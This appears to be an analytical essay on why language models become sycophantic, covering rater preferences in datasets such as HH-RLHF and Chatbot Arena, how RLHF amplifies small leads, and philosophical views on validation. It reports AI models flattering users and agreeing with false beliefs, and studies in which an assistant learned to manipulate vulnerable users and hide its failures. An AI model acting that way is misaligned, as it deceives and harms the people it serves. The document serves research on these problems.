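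This is close to the test with two equally accurate comments, but several explanations remain possible. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian counts as a match, and so does encouragement for a conspiracy theorist. Sharma and colleagues also did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

In Sharma and colleagues' test with misconceptions, every user was supposed to be wrong. The test covered 266 false beliefs, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. The answers that agreed with the user were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 answers for each belief and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers who chose one of these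 answers may simply have believed it.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the deceptive answers higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the deceptive answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the deceptive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore seems to reflect a preference for answers that give reasons.

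### Small margins and many ties

In a larger study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers split each choice into pairs of answers.

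An AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly validates it). The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
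|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. A tie doesn't show that the rater was indifferent to validation, because neither answer offered more of it than the other. In Community Alignment, annotators picked the single most agreeable of the four answers only 5.3% of the time, but that doesn't show indifference either, because ties often left no single most agreeable answer to pick.

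Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer led by about 0.35 in log-odds in HH-RLHF, 0.36 in Chatbot Arena and 0.10 in Community Alignment. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people preferred the affirming assistant by about 0.88. Voters in the three datasets may care just as much about validation as the people in the experiment, but show a smaller preference because two ordinary answers may be only one step apart on the grader's scale.

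The grader's mistakes could also make the margins look too small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI graders. The margins stayed between +7% and +11% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and between +1.5% and +3.4% in Community Alignment. But when two graders judged the same pair, they agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54 to 61% of the time. If a grader mixed up the more and less agreeable answers in one out of five pairs at random, and its labels showed the more agreeable answer winning 59% of the time, the true figure would be 65%.

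### When the user is wrong

If raters rewarded flattery for its own sake, they should favour agreeable answers at least as much when the user is wrong as when she is right. The table shows some of the margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for valid and weaker claims.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
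| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when the user was right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against agreement with invalid moral claims, and more clearly against agreement with users' unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7%). If raters had a general preference for flattery, we would expect the opposite.

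Chatbot Arena is the exception, with voters favouring agreement most when the user made an invalid moral claim, by a margin of +23.4%. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, the minimum for inclusion. Even at that size, chance could move the margin by only about 13 points in either direction, so the result is probably not just luck. But an AI grader decided which moral claims were invalid, and some voters may have had good reasons to disagree with it.

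Raters also have a legitimate reason to dislike disagreement, because assistants sometimes object to correct claims. When only one of two Chatbot Arena answers made an unwarranted objection, voters chose the other answer 74% of the time. When only one answer wrongly agreed with the user, they chose it 55% of the time. The corresponding figures were 61% and 50% in Community Alignment, and 59% and 58% in HH-RLHF. In Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, then, people rejected unwarranted objections more consistently than they chose wrongful agreement.

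The margin also depended on how open the user seemed to criticism. The grader rated openness as low if users were defensive, treated the matter as settled or signalled that they wanted validation. When Chatbot Arena users made valid claims, the margin was +21.8% for those with low openness and +13.4% for those who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5%, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

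Chatbot Arena users vote on their own chats, so we would expect this pattern if people who want validation vote for it. But people who treat a matter as settled are probably more confident that they are right. If they are wrong, they may reward agreement because they think it is accurate.

These findings weaken the simple explanation that models flatter us because raters like flattery. Some people, particularly users with a moral position to defend, may still reward unearned agreement. The findings also suggest that a reward model could learn to favour agreement even if raters made no mistakes and had no preference for validation.

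Suppose users are right in 90 out of 100 requests, and careful raters always choose the answer that judges the claim correctly. The agreeing answer wins 90 times. A reward model that can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones can still predict most of these votes by scoring agreement higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. It will then score agreement too highly in the other ten cases, although every rater voted correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this overgeneralisation and recommend checking and reweighting the data by whether users' claims are valid. They did not train a model on the three datasets, so they have not shown how much the problem matters in practice.

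### Sympathy and good reasons

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured emotional validation, such as telling someone that her feelings are understandable. In answers to 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSYS, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, 38% of the preferred answers were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4%. Both differences were statistically significant.

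The preferred answers also made more tentative suggestions and gave fewer direct instructions (58% against 54% in the advice requests, and 47% against 41% in HH-RLHF). But they were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This suggests that people like a gentle manner more than having their assumptions accepted.

The paper concludes that preference datasets reward "social sycophancy", its term for excessive protection of the user's self-image. This conclusion may be too strong, because the comparison does not separate deserved validation from undeserved. For example, one answer that the paper labels sycophantic tells a new mother that it is normal to find making friends awkward. Some of the preferences are also not human, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback.

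In the same paper, AI models validated people who asked for advice in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for human advisers. A difference of 1 to 5 points in the preference data looks too small to explain this gap, unless training greatly enlarges small differences or models also learn to validate people in another way, such as from the sample answers developers show them.

PRISM is useful because participants rated answers in their own conversations, two to four at a time. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,960 of these conversations in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*. They used an automatic classifier to estimate the probability that each answer showed reasoning and nuance, compassion, respect and other qualities.

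Reasoning and nuance predicted high ratings far better than compassion did. By the study's coefficients, a 10-point rise in compassion went with a score about 2% higher, while the same rise in reasoning and nuance went with a score about 13% higher and about 11% higher odds of being the top answer. (Kyrychenko and colleagues give 24% and 18% for reasoning because they divide the effect of a 0-to-100 rise by ten, which overstates the effect of a small step.) Reasoning mattered most in conversations about controversial subjects, where we might expect people to want support for their opinions.

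However, the study did not measure agreement, and an answer can be compassionate or well reasoned whether or not it agrees with the user. People who thought AI should reflect their own values gave less credit than others did for reasoning and more for curiosity, such as follow-up questions. Giving less credit for reasoning could be a sign that they wanted validation, but an assistant can ask follow-up questions without agreeing.

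### Who is being validated

A paid annotator who judges someone else's chat receives no validation from it. The annotator may still prefer an answer that tells the user her lunch-delivery plan is ready to launch over one that points out that the plan leaves out wages.

An annotator might favour a validating answer out of sympathy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that seems supportive or saves the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's belief. This is a preference about how an assistant should treat somebody else. The annotator might want a stranger to hear encouragement but prefer blunt criticism of her own plans, or the reverse.

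The annotator might also share the user's opinion. If she thinks that office lunches can't fail, she will probably find the encouraging comment more accurate. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. If the opinion is false, her vote is rater error. But she may also enjoy seeing her opinion confirmed, like the newspaper readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. Then she has a taste for validation, even though the assistant is talking to someone else.

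A rater can vote for praise because it is about her only if the plan being praised is her own. Chatbot Arena's voters are in this position, while the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only had to imagine that the plan was theirs.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the requests also judge the answers. They reason that someone with a misconception is likely to write it into her request and then vote for the answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not have the same misconception.

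The existing datasets give the conjecture mixed support. Chatbot Arena has by far the largest margin for invalid moral claims, as the conjecture predicts. But its overall margin is slightly smaller than that of HH-RLHF, and its users preferred less agreeable answers when they were wrong and open to criticism. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people become more defensive when a serious problem is their own and more careful when it is someone else's. But the datasets also contain different requests and answers, so we can't be sure that the raters' role caused the difference.

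Even if the conjecture is right, we still won't know whether the people who write the requests are mistaken or enjoy the validation, because either would make them favour agreement more than an independent rater does. A researcher could learn more by showing the same two comments on the lunch-delivery plan to its author, to strangers who share her optimism and to strangers who don't. Suppose they choose the flattering comment 65%, 55% and 45% of the time, respectively. Sharing her optimism would then add about 0.40 to the log-odds of choosing that comment, and being the author would add another 0.42.

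The second figure might still reflect more than pleasure at being validated. The author may know something the strangers don't, such as that her brother has agreed to make the deliveries for free. The researcher would have to give all the raters the same facts before treating the difference as a preference for validation.

### What raters are asked to judge

Suppose a company shows an annotator two comments, one critical and one flattering, and asks which is more helpful. She knows the critical one would help more, but picks the flattering one because she enjoys reading it. Her answer is wrong, but it accurately reflects what she likes.

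The annotator knows which comment is better, so her vote is not rater error. Her preference is real, but that does not excuse her mistake in the task. The company will draw the wrong conclusion from her vote if it wanted to know what helps people. If it wanted to know what people enjoy, it should have asked that, preferably of the people who will use the assistant.

But raters' instructions often let them favor answers they enjoy. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer, and one who thought the woman with the lunch plan needed encouragement could reasonably count encouragement as help. In the test with misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers only which answer was better. A Chatbot Arena user who votes for the answer she likes in her own chat isn't really breaking a rule.

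The same vote can therefore be a mistake in one dataset and a proper answer in another. Instructions can also hide a preference for validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment may have encouraged annotators to think more explicitly about values. If so, its small margin could reflect what annotators think an assistant should do, and they might vote differently in their own chats.

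### Moods that raters share

Developers often have several people judge the same answers and treat agreement as a sign of quality. This can catch a careless annotator, but not an influence that affects all annotators similarly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could be such an influence. After many hours reading about abuse or self-harm, annotators may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. People who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material, could all change in this way and still agree with each other.

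They illustrate the idea with made-up numbers. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgments and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An answer that would otherwise win half the time then wins 53% of the time, because 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Its lead in the reward model would be about 0.12, similar to the 0.10 lead that the more agreeable answers had in Community Alignment.

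Adding more raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and it would add less information than their number suggests. If a company hires 1,000 people in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1, their votes carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

There is no direct evidence yet that annotators exhausted by distressing requests prefer gentler answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on reports about content moderators, who do similar work for some of the same contractors. If annotators do have this preference, it isn't necessarily a mistake, since the gentler answer may be what they would want to hear then. But users not under the same strain may want something else. A company could check by comparing the same annotator's votes before and after a run of distressing requests, but outside researchers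 often lack the records to do this.

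## Does training on a real preference reproduce it or exaggerate it?

In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons, excluding ties. A reward model can learn this preference exactly, and an assistant trained with it may still give the more agreeable answer 97% of the time. The reward model only predicts how people vote between two answers. Training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, and nothing in the usual method keeps how often it gives the agreeable answer close to how often people voted for it.

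### How a small lead grows

Developers usually train the assistant to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this stage. Shapira and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − (1/β) · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β sets the pressure to earn reward, because a larger β shrinks the penalty. For each request, the best solution is

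π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose the assistant can make only validating or critical comments on the lunch-delivery plan, and all the comments of one type have the same score. The formula then becomes

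odds of a validating comment = (base model's odds) × (raters' odds)^β

The raters' odds of choosing the more agreeable answer were 1.43 to 1 in HH-RLHF and 1.10 to 1 in Community Alignment. The table shows how often the trained assistant would validate the user if the base model did so half the time.

| Pressure | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 59% | 52% |
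| β = 5 | 85% | 62% |
| β = 10 | 97% | 73% |

At β = 1 the assistant reproduces the votes, but only because the base model was evenly balanced. If the base model validated 20% of the time, training on HH-RLHF would raise that to 26% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 10.

These pressures are not extreme. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested penalties equivalent to a β of 1, 2 and 10. They also note that without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the assistant give the majority's answer every time. But a value of β is hard to interpret unless you know the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Real training also stops before it reaches the best solution, so the table can't be used to predict what any particular assistant will do.

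The example treats agreeableness as the reason people chose the winning answers, but some of those answers may also have been more accurate or better written. Sharma and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for other features, was at most 56%, but even a 56% preference would produce validation 92% of the time at β = 10.

The example also gives every validating comment the same score. A real reward model scores some higher than others, and training moves the assistant towards the highest. If the two answers in a pair usually differ by one step on the seven-point agreeableness scale that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, and the reward model extrapolates linearly from that difference, it would predict that 89% of raters prefer the most agreeable comment to the most critical one, although few raters may have compared such a pair. Naveed and Fain's participants liked a strongly sycophantic assistant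 no more than the default one, so the linear extrapolation could easily be wrong.

A founder's votes could favor validation 59% of the time for different reasons, and whether 97% is an exaggeration depends on the reason. If she slightly but consistently prefers validation and votes a little erratically, an assistant that nearly always validates her is giving her what she prefers. If she wants encouragement on some occasions and criticism on others, the same assistant will be wrong almost every time she wants criticism.

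### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that does not need two neat types of comment. For any feature g of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user,

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is positive when answers with the feature also tend to have a high e^(β·r). Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers tend to score well for any reason, even if the reward model has no specific preference for agreement.

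For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the base model's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) among agreeing and correcting answers. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge "effectively eliminates" the amplification. That is true under mild pressure but not under strong pressure. With the odds from HH-RLHF, a base model that validates 1% of the time would do so 1.4% of the time at β = 1, but 26% of the time at β = 10.

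A few exceptional answers can also reverse the direction in which training shifts the share of flattery. Suppose half the base model's comments on the lunch plan are flattering and score 1. Of the critical comments, nine in ten score 0, and one in ten explains the missing wages kindly, suggests new prices and scores 3. At β = 0.5, training raises the share of flattering comments from 50% to 55%. At β = 2, it cuts the share to 15%, because the assistant now gives the excellent criticism most of the time. If the exceptional comments had been flattering instead, a higher β would have increased the share of flattery.

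Shapira and colleagues connect the scores to the votes using mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry rule fits the votes, this average equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting answers. When the average is positive, mild training increases agreement.

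The average log-odds can be negative even if agreeing answers win most of the time. Suppose nine in ten flattering comments each beat the criticism 60% of the time, and the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Flattering comments win 54% of the pairs overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.1. Mild training would then slightly reduce flattery, mainly by removing the gushing comments.

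None of this depends on why people voted the way they did. In the earlier example, the mistaken raters and the validation-seeking raters gave the flattering comment the same lead of 0.41, so at β = 10, training on either group's votes produces an assistant that flatters about 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues nevertheless call the lead "systematic bias in human annotators' preferences". "Bias" suits their subject, agreement with false beliefs, but their proofs use only the probabilities of the votes. Correcting mistaken raters removes the lead and its amplification when the lead came from their mistakes. If raters still want validation afterward, the lead remains and training will still enlarge it.

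### What happens in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or doubts the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

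This also means that correction scored higher on most prompts. The 30–40% figure does not measure how many people want validation. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and a model that cannot identify the correct answer to a trivia question may favor whichever reply sounds better. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions used to produce the agreeing answers could also have made them more encouraging or assertive. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so some of the agreement may have been warranted.

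Whether the reward model scored agreement higher did predict how sycophancy changed as selection for high scores increased. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

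Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed the growth during training, though with an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading rules that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for that. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each set of rules.

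After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The theory predicts that the gap will grow under a fixed set of rules, but it grew far less than in the worked example. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

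Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the largest challenge to the idea that preference training causes sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three families of open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered sycophancy in another four and made no difference in one.

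Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. On *ELEPHANT*'s measure of social sycophancy, the models scored 41–53% after learning to predict text and 75–84% after learning from sample answers. Preference training then changed the scores by at most 4 points in either direction.

These results are consistent with the theorems, which predict an increase only where agreeing answers score higher. They also show that an assistant can be very sycophantic even when training does not exaggerate the raters' preference. Preference training can also spread sycophancy that doesn't come from anyone's preference for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained on neutral pairs of answers can come to abandon correct answers more readily when a user objects, depending on which model wrote the pairs.

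### One mild taste or two opposing ones

A 60% majority could mean that six in ten raters always choose the validating comment and the rest always choose the critical one, or that every rater chooses the validating comment 60% of the time. The reward model gives the validating comment the same reward lead in both cases, so at β = 10 the assistant again validates about 98% of the time.

If people share a mild preference, nearly everyone gets the comment they lean towards, but if people are divided, four in ten almost always get a comment they would have rejected. A developer could tell which is true by showing the same people similar pairs several times, since each person would vote consistently only if they were divided.

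*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, and so is the question she was answering if a developer pools data from different tasks. HH-RLHF, for instance, combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness.

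"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a reward model fitted to many people's pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count, meaning each answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs. Borda count ignores how much each person cares. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on votes from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly harms the students who need it. Training could favor validation in the same way if most people enjoy it a little and a few take bad advice because of it.

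The ranking also depends on which other answers raters see. Suppose six in ten raters like a flattering comment best, a kind criticism next and a harsh criticism least, while the other four prefer the kind criticism, then the harsh one, then the flattery. If the developer compares only the flattery and the kind criticism, the flattery wins 60% of the votes. If the developer adds the harsh criticism and compares every pair equally often, the flattery still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the kind criticism wins 70% because every rater prefers it to the harsh one. The kind criticism now has the highest score, although most raters still prefer the flattery.

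### Learning whom to please

Pooling matters less when the conversation shows what sort of person the user is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model on approval from simulated users. Some users approved when the assistant encouraged harmful plans or hid its own failures. The assistant learned to do both, often within a few rounds of training.

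The researchers then made only 2% of the users in one setting reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else. A score for encouragement pooled across all users would have been very low, because 98% of them did not reward it. The average can therefore look acceptable while the assistant treats a small group badly.

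Williams and colleagues list a preference for validation as one of several reasons why people might reward bad answers, along with short-sightedness and not seeing what the assistant has done. Their experiment does not separate these reasons. Its users were language models following instructions, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people seldom make these traits so obvious. Continued safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

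Later evidence suggests that ordinary models also respond to signs of what the user wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies. The models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with 14% of messages from users who seemed most open to it. This fits the voting in Chatbot Arena, where people less open to criticism favoured agreement more, but the test does not show that the models learned the pattern from votes.

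### Could a stronger penalty restore the proportions?

A strong enough penalty would prevent the exaggeration. With β at 1 and an even base model, the assistant would validate 59% of the time. But this is hard to rely on. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty can leave the assistant with practically one answer even when the training works as intended. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that the penalty merely opposes this tendency and needs careful tuning.

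A stronger penalty also keeps the assistant closer to a base model that may already be unbalanced. If raters are evenly split, training leaves the base model's proportions unchanged at any β, so a model that validated 80% of the time will continue to do so. In the models Yang and colleagues tested, a stronger penalty would have preserved much of the sycophancy that came from the sample answers.

The penalty also applies to everything else the assistant learns. Suppose 80% of raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one. With an even base model, the assistant would give the wrong answer 20% of the time at β = 1 and almost never at β = 10. For questions like this, we want training to exaggerate the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for the assistant's answers to match the proportions of raters' preferences only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. But a founder's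 request for comments on her plan involves both fact and taste.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory makes the assistant match the reward model exactly. Their first version could produce unnatural text, because it also spread probability over meaningless answers. A second version applied the bonus only to answers to which the base model gave a reasonably high probability. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, this cut their measure of the mismatch between the assistant and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, which still left much of the mismatch.

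Matching the proportions would also leave some people without the type of comment they want. If six in ten people always want validation and the assistant gives it to a random 60% of all people, 52% would get the type they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it validated everybody.

### Would personal reward models help?

With a separate reward model for each person, the assistant could validate those who like it and criticise those who don't. This would solve the problem of averaging, but most people will never cast enough votes for a developer to learn their preference. A developer would need about 120 votes from one person, on pairs that differ in validation, to distinguish someone who chooses validation 59% of the time from someone who is indifferent.

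The exaggeration would persist even with a perfect personal reward model. If a founder chooses the validating comment 59% of the time, then by the same formula she gets validation 97% of the time at β = 10. This is fine if her taste is steady, but bad if she wants criticism whenever money is at stake and her reward model has not learned to recognise those occasions.

Developers more often personalise an assistant by giving it a description of the user than by retraining it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles described invented people and did not record whether they liked validation,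 so the models were not following a stated preference for it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, and suggests that models often personalise their answers by mirroring the user. But context about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, so an assistant can know a lot about someone without agreeing with her more.

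## Does a real wish for validation deserve to be satisfied?

Even if a developer overcame these problems and could give each person exactly as much validation as she wants, we would still have to decide whether the assistant should provide it. Economists and philosophers disagree about when getting what you want is good for you, and some AI researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to aim at.

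One case helps compare these views. The founder's lunch service is now running, and her brother makes the deliveries. When a delivery arrives an hour late, she shouts at him in front of the customer, then finds she had given him the wrong address. That evening she tells her assistant that the quarrel was her fault and that she will deal with it tomorrow, but tonight she wants someone to take her side.

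She has the facts right. The assistant could comfort her by saying how miserable it is to fall out with someone she loves, or it could do what she literally asked and tell her that her brother should have checked the address. Suppose she would enjoy the second reply more.

### Letting her decide

The case for giving her that reply starts from the idea that adults should judge for themselves what is good for them. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes an ideal, shared by many economists, of measuring a person's welfare by her own view of what is good for her or what she wants, and overriding that view only to serve other people's interests. You can hold this ideal without thinking that people always know what is good for them, if you value their autonomy or doubt that anyone else knows better.

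Comfort is also valuable in itself. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss a two-year-old who wants chocolate. The pleasure is real, so the child isn't making a mistake, and a parent who limits the chocolate is openly overruling the child. An assistant that refuses to take the founder's side likewise overrules an adult who knows all the facts.

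Many behavioural economists try to soften this charge of paternalism by arguing that an adviser serves people's real preferences by steering them towards what they would choose with full information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification. They object that it imagines a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, whose wishes our ordinary psychology distorts, when nobody has shown that such an agent would have a preference in every choice.

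In one experiment they discuss, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Letting the time of day affect the choice seems irrational, but we can't tell from that whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

Infante and colleagues also consider Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a counterpart called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. But he may still be unable to work out which matters more, in which case Joe has no true preference for the cafeteria to satisfy.

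The founder may similarly want support in the evening and frankness in the morning. She is calmer in the morning, but no rule of reasoning determines how much honesty she should give up for comfort in the evening. Overlooking the missing wages, by contrast, is plainly a mistake for someone who wants to make a profit. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity.

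Thoma agrees that people don't have a complete set of rational preferences hidden inside them, but thinks economists can still say which of many options serve a person better. She defends a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel that first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. It then counts one option as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If the founder picks support at night and frankness in the morning, neither is better for her by this test. The test therefore gives no grounds for claiming that an assistant serves her welfare by lecturing her or by flattering her.

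The argument for deferring to people is strongest when they know what they are choosing. Some participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not, because they thought the affirming assistant was objective.

### What she would want on reflection

Perhaps an assistant should satisfy a wish only if the person endorses it on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act, while another is content to be an addict. The founder may likewise be ashamed of needing an ally, or she may think it is only human to want one after a bad day. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not welfare, but his distinction gives us a reason to treat her wish differently in these two cases.

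The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. The founder knows the facts, but an hour after a quarrel she may not be in that state of mind. If she waits until she is calm, though, she may have forgotten how much the comfort was worth, just as workers who choose next week's snack after a good lunch may forget what hunger feels like.

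Thoma mentions another problem with asking what a better-informed person would want. Someone who already knew everything in the library might have no desire to read, but that doesn't settle whether she should read now, before she knows it. Similarly, a founder who had made peace with the quarrel wouldn't want comfort, but that doesn't settle whether to comfort a founder who is still upset about it.

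The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. An informed version of the founder could want her upset self to have some comfort tonight, as long as it didn't stop her from apologising tomorrow.

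In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the conflict between impulse and reflection on an online platform. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of the user. Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average and costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item whatever system 2 wants. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W. The expected value of a visit to system 2 is therefore

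(v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − W·p / (1 − p)

The first part comes from the items system 2 wants, which number 1/(1 − q) on average. The second part is the loss from the extra items system 1 then consumes.

Suppose each comforting reply the founder wants adds 2 to the conversation's value for her, and each reply she reads, wanted or not, subtracts 1. If q is 0.8, she wants five replies on average. If p is 0.5, she reads six, one more than she wants, and the conversation is worth 4. If the developer makes the replies more gripping and p rises to 0.8, she reads nine, and the value falls to 1. If p were 0.9, the value would be −4, and she would stop using the assistant, because system 2 decides whether to start a conversation.

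A longer conversation can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0.5 but the founder wants more replies, so that q rises to 0.9, the conversation grows to eleven replies and its value rises to 9. The developer can't distinguish these cases by length alone.

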